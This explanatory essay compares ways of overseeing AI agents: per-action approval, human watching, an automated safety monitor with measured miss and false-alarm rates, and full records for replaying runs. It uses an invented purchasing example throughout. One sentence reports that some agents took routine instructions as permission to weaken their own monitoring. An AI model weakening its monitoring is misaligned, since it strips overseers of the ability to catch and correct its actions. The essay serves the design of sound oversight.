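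Some evidence from Claude Code suggests that people watch the agent as it works. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, even though the experienced users approved fewer actions individually. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to stepping in when necessary. It advises governments not to require approval of every action, though it has a commercial interest in that advice. The reasons for interrupting show that users watched the quality of the work, but they don't show that users watched for danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

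Watching the whole run doesn't require a decision point, but it works only if trouble becomes visible early enough for someone to act. An agent that deletes a customer database at step 3 gives a watcher no warning. A person also can't follow everything. At 20 seconds a step, reading a run of 1,000 steps would take about five and a half hours.

Companies can automate oversight. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then judges whether each new action is safe and within what the user authorised. It judges one action at a time but takes some of the run into account. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed.

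Such a program has to balance missed dangers against false alarms. Anthropic uses a quick check, followed by a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. The quick check alone would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower one reduced this to 0.4%. But the two together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

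Even when a check rarely flags harmless actions, most of its alarms can be false if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the combined rates, the program would stop about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones. With the quick check alone, it would stop about nine dangerous actions and 849 harmless ones. A manager who had to investigate all those alarms would soon be as tired as someone who approves every command.

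The agent also must not be able to weaken its own monitoring, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken theirs.

### What a record needs for reconstruction

Researchers were working on records of automated decisions well before companies used language models as agents. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposed recording the data flows that lead to a decision or action, and the effects that follow. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, drew on administrative law's approach to reviewing human decisions. They treat automated decision-making as a process that begins before a decision and continues after it, and propose keeping records suited to each part.

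Both approaches suit the filter order, because an investigator could trace the old supplier list and the lost rule without first identifying a decisive step. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) instead asks for a single record, made at the time of the decision, that is enough on its own to understand the decision. The auditor would not have to piece together material from many steps. But the agent no longer had the spending rule when it placed the order, so a record of what it was considering then would omit the rule too. A form with a required field for the spending limit might have exposed the gap.

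To reconstruct a run in detail, and to let the model choose again from any step, a company would need to keep roughly the following:

| What to keep | What it would show in the filter order |
|---|---|
| The exact context at each step | The spending rule is present at step 8 and missing at step 10 |
| The full text of retrieved documents | The supplier list is two years old |
| The text before and after each summary | The summary at step 9 drops the rule |
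| Every version of the plan | The agent moves from 400 filters to buying in bulk |
| The exact model version and its settings | Whether a later test uses the same model |
| Tool inputs and results, including errors | The prices the agent saw and the order it sent |

Small omissions can spoil such a record. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial tasks. For some models, the logs recorded a temperature of zero, although the software had never sent that setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens. The software had also replaced the tool results in the logs with empty lists in cases where the agent's decision had varied, which were the cases where an investigator would most want to see those results.

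### Playing a run back and running it again

People use "replay" for two different procedures. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores every response from the model and its tools, then feeds them back in to reproduce the original run exactly, without calling the model again. The other procedure, resampling, needs new responses from the model, but it can show what else the agent might have done, which replaying stored responses can't.

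*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) combines the two by playing back some parts of a run from the record and running the rest with new code. For example, an engineer could play back the first eight steps of the filter order and then try a different way of summarising at step 9. Recording added 23 microseconds per call, but Chawla and Koul tested the method on only six failures, using simulated model responses.

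A model on a provider's servers may give different responses to exactly the same text, even if it always chooses the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to servers processing several users' requests together, because the number of requests can change the order in which numbers are added. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so that order can affect the result. For example, typical computer arithmetic gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). In a model, the difference is usually tiny, but occasionally it makes a different token the most likely one, which may change everything the model writes afterwards.

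The server's earlier work can also affect whether a rerun produces the same output. An agent sends its growing context again at every step, so servers save time by reusing calculations for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared runs with and without this reuse on 80 agent tasks. For one small model, the outputs differed in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's numbers were stored less precisely. Without reuse, repeated runs matched exactly. A company could therefore reproduce a run exactly on its own machines by turning off this reuse, but having the exact context isn't always enough to reproduce a run on another company's machines.

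Providers have little reason to offer exact repetition to everyone. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a server with 11 simultaneous requests and found that its output fell by 56% when one of them required exact repetition. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may also change the model behind a name without announcing it.

An engineer who resamples a run to see how much the outcome varies needs the same context and the same model, but she does not need to reproduce identical tokens. If the provider has withdrawn the model, she cannot resample it, however complete the record is.

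She also has to decide what counts as the same outcome. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, an agent made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26%. In one case about a negative trade price, it quarantined the data every time, but called a tool to alert a human in only one run. An engineer who compared only the final decisions would have missed that difference.

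### Storage, privacy and orders that nobody can repeat

Storage is probably the easiest requirement to manage. If a run had 1,000 steps, each with a context of 100,000 tokens, saving every context in full would take about 400 megabytes. Most of each context repeats the one before, so saving only the changes would take much less.

Privacy is a harder problem. The purchasing agent's record would contain little beyond catalogues and prices, but the hiring agent's would contain 500 people's applications, perhaps many times over. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes recording software that stores full prompts and responses even at its "minimal" setting, and its scanner for secrets can miss passwords and personal data. A company could keep only *hashes*, short codes that change if the text changes. These could show that someone had altered a document, but not what it contained. So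 a company that deletes applicants' details to protect their privacy may also be unable to explain why the agent left out 40 applicants.

Some actions are unsafe to repeat. If an engineer reran step 22 with the real tool, the company might receive another 1,200 filters. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's software therefore sorts tools by their effects and blocks those that could change something, unless the operator allows them. It can use the recorded result instead, but only if the agent makes the same request. If the agent asks a different supplier for a price during the replay, there is no recorded answer, and the replay fails by default. An engineer who wants to explore alternatives has to build a simulated supplier, and her results will depend on how realistic the simulation is.

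### The filter order under each design

If the company had used each design on its own, the results might have been as follows:

| Design | When it could catch the problem | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Step 22, when the manager sees an order for $14,400 | Everything, if she approves out of habit |
| Approval of orders above $10,000 | Step 22, before the company spends anything | The old supplier list, and large purchases split into smaller orders |
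| Watching the whole run | Step 9 or 10, when the rule disappears and the plan changes | Both changes, if nobody is looking for them |
| Full record for reconstruction | After someone notices the invoice | Nothing in the table of records above, but too late to stop the order |

Requiring approval only for large orders takes the least effort of these options and assumes the least. The finance manager would see few enough prompts to take each one seriously. But two orders of 600 filters each would cost $7,200 apiece and pass without approval. The company could prevent this by applying the limit to the total ordered in a day or a month.

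A watcher would have more time, since about eight minutes passed in the invented log between the faulty summary and the order. A person supervising several agents could easily miss the fault, but a simple program could check after each summary whether the spending rule was still there. It would raise few false alarms because it would look for one particular rule instead of anything unusual. At step 22, a checker like the one in auto mode could compare the order with the spending limit if it still had the user's opening message. It would probably not notice the old supplier list, because Anthropic's checker doesn't see the documents an agent retrieves.

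Only the full record would reliably lead the company to that list. If the agent had kept the rule and ordered 400 filters for $5,600, Northgate would still have been an expensive choice, and a gate at $10,000 would not have stopped the order. With the record, the company could correct its files before the next purchase. If it checked the record automatically within the two hours Northgate might allow for cancellation, it could also save the money on this one.
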